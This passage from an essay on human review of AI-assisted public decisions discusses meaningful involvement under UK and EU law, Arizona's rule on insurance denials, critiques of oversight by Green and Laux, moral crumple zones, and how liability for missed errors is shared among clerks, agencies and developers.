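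A reviewer can therefore have two legal roles, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which advises London's public services. A reviewer who takes a real part before the decision can keep it outside the rules on solely automated decisions. Where those rules do apply, one safeguard they require is a reviewer who steps in afterwards if the person affected asks. For the first role, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

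Passing a stage gate can change an organisation's legal position as well as its staffing. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide on small hardship grants, and a clerk approves each result. If the agency switches to checking a sample after release, the clerk will no longer influence most decisions before they take effect. In the UK, the agency would then have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Under the GDPR, it would also need to qualify for one of the exceptions to the ban on such decisions. These requirements don't apply to replies about opening hours, which involve no decision about a person.

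It is harder to say whether 22 seconds of review is meaningful. A clerk may have full authority to change a refusal but too little time to find out whether she should. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version should follow later in the year, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

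Arizona has a more specific rule for health insurance denials. Under House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review any denial of a claim or of prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI system. The law thus requires review by a qualified person where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment. However, a medical director with a long queue could still sign hundreds of denials a day and claim to have used independent judgement on each.

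Regulators could test such claims instead of relying on job descriptions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) sets out a range of methods, from checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the agency's clerk has a reject button and the authority to use it, but showing that she rejects bad refusals would require something like deliberately adding errors to the cases she reviews. Experiments cost more, so regulators could reasonably require them for benefit decisions and accept a checklist for less serious ones.

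### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once somebody is checking. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for officials and vendors to avoid responsibility, since a person appears to be in charge.

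Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in a decision, the agency would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

In several of the experiments on reviewers, people corrected well under half of the AI's errors, which supports part of Green's case. But a reviewer who stops 40% of errors still does some good, so Green's argument depends heavily on what would have happened without the oversight rule. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 benefit claims. An AI system would wrongly refuse 100, and reviewers would catch 45 of those, leaving 55. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, review spares 45 people a wrong refusal. If it bought the system only because having a reviewer made it seem safe, 15 more people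 are wrongly refused than before.

There is little direct evidence about which of these happens more often. Green's account is still plausible, because officials use oversight to reassure critics, as Utah officials did when the Medical Licensing Board objected to Doctronic's pilot.

Green's proposal also has a practical difficulty, because an agency needs evidence that oversight works before it can use the system, but some of the best evidence comes from using it. Shadow mode and seeded errors solve much of this problem, since an agency can test its reviewers on old cases without affecting anyone. Requiring such a test and a public consultation would be excessive for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours, but it seems reasonable for decisions about benefits.

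Others defend oversight for reasons that don't depend on catching many errors. A person who loses a benefit may want somebody to hear her side, give reasons and have the power to change the result. An official can do this even if he would not have spotted the mistake himself, because she can point it out to him. This is a good argument for a right to human review after a decision, but it gives little support for relying on a rushed official to approve the decision beforehand, when nobody has told him what is wrong. Later review also doesn't help people who never discover that they have lost something.

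Johann Laux, who co-wrote the paper on automation bias, would fix human oversight instead. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows from democracies, which limit officials' power and make them answer to others rather than assuming they are reliable. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, giving them fixed terms, having several people decide together and letting others challenge the result.

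Laux and Green both want institutions to stop assuming that human review works. The main difference is that Green wants evidence that it works before a system is adopted, whereas Laux concentrates on limiting the damage when an overseer fails. Green's approach is safer when errors are serious and hard to reverse. Laux's is more practical for low-risk work, although several of his safeguards would be too expensive for routine letters.

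### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame, even if she had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming her protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using.

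The Tempe crash also partly fits this pattern. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she had no say in how Uber designed the test.

A clerk with three minutes per draft is in a similar position, though with much less at stake. Suppose she reads 100 drafts a day, 1% are wrong and she catches 70% of those. She will miss 0.3 errors a day on average, or about six in a month of 20 working days. Her managers can predict this before she starts. Yet when one of those errors causes somebody to lose a grant, the log will record that she approved the draft but not who decided that three minutes was enough. If the agency disciplined clerks after three missed errors, she would reach the limit in about ten working days while doing the job as well as the agency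 expected.

Reviewers should still answer for some errors. A clerk who has enough time but approves drafts without opening them has failed at something she controlled. The table divides the agency's errors by who could most easily have prevented them.

| Why the wrong reply went out | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The clerk had time to read the draft but didn't | The clerk |
| The clerk had 22 seconds | The manager who set the workload |
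| The briefing pack contained last year's deadline | The team that maintains the pack |
| The person had an open appeal in a system clerks can't see | The managers who designed the review |
| The developer changed the model without warning, and it began inventing rules | The developer |
| The assistant made errors at the rate the agency had accepted | The official who approved its use |

The person who lost the grant shouldn't have to work out which row applies. The three obvious candidates for a claim each have drawbacks.

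Making the reviewer answer to the public would give her a strong reason to be careful. But she probably couldn't compensate anyone, and she can't shorten the queue or correct the model. She might protect herself by rejecting any draft that seemed slightly doubtful, which would use up the time the assistant was meant to save.

A developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once, so there is a good case for making it pay for the harm its faults cause. The EU is moving in this direction. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member countries had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and people injured by a defect don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial losses such as a missed grant. A developer also can't control whether the agency updates its briefing pack or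 gives its clerks enough time.

Liability for a missed error should usually start with the deploying organisation. It chose the task, the workload and the point at which to reduce review, and it can afford to correct mistakes. Having to compensate people for missed errors also gives it a reason to measure those errors. It can then recover money from the developer if the model was at fault. A small agency may struggle to do so, because a large supplier can refuse to accept liability in its contract and knows much more about how the model fails.

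The EU's rules only partly correct that imbalance. According to the European Commission, an organisation that gives a general AI system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties for that use. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then tell the organisation about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for testing. But the provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly stated in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignored such a warning and used a general chatbot to assess benefit claims could become responsible for a model it can't examine.

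The agency should settle these matters before its pilot starts. Its contract could require the developer to disclose known faults and pay for errors caused by unannounced changes. The agency official who approves the pilot should sign for its expected number of missed errors as well as its benefits. The log should record each approval together with the number of drafts the clerk had to read that day. An investigator who finds a clerk's name on a wrong refusal will then also find that she had 22 seconds to read that draft, that she had 599 others to read that day, and who assigned them.
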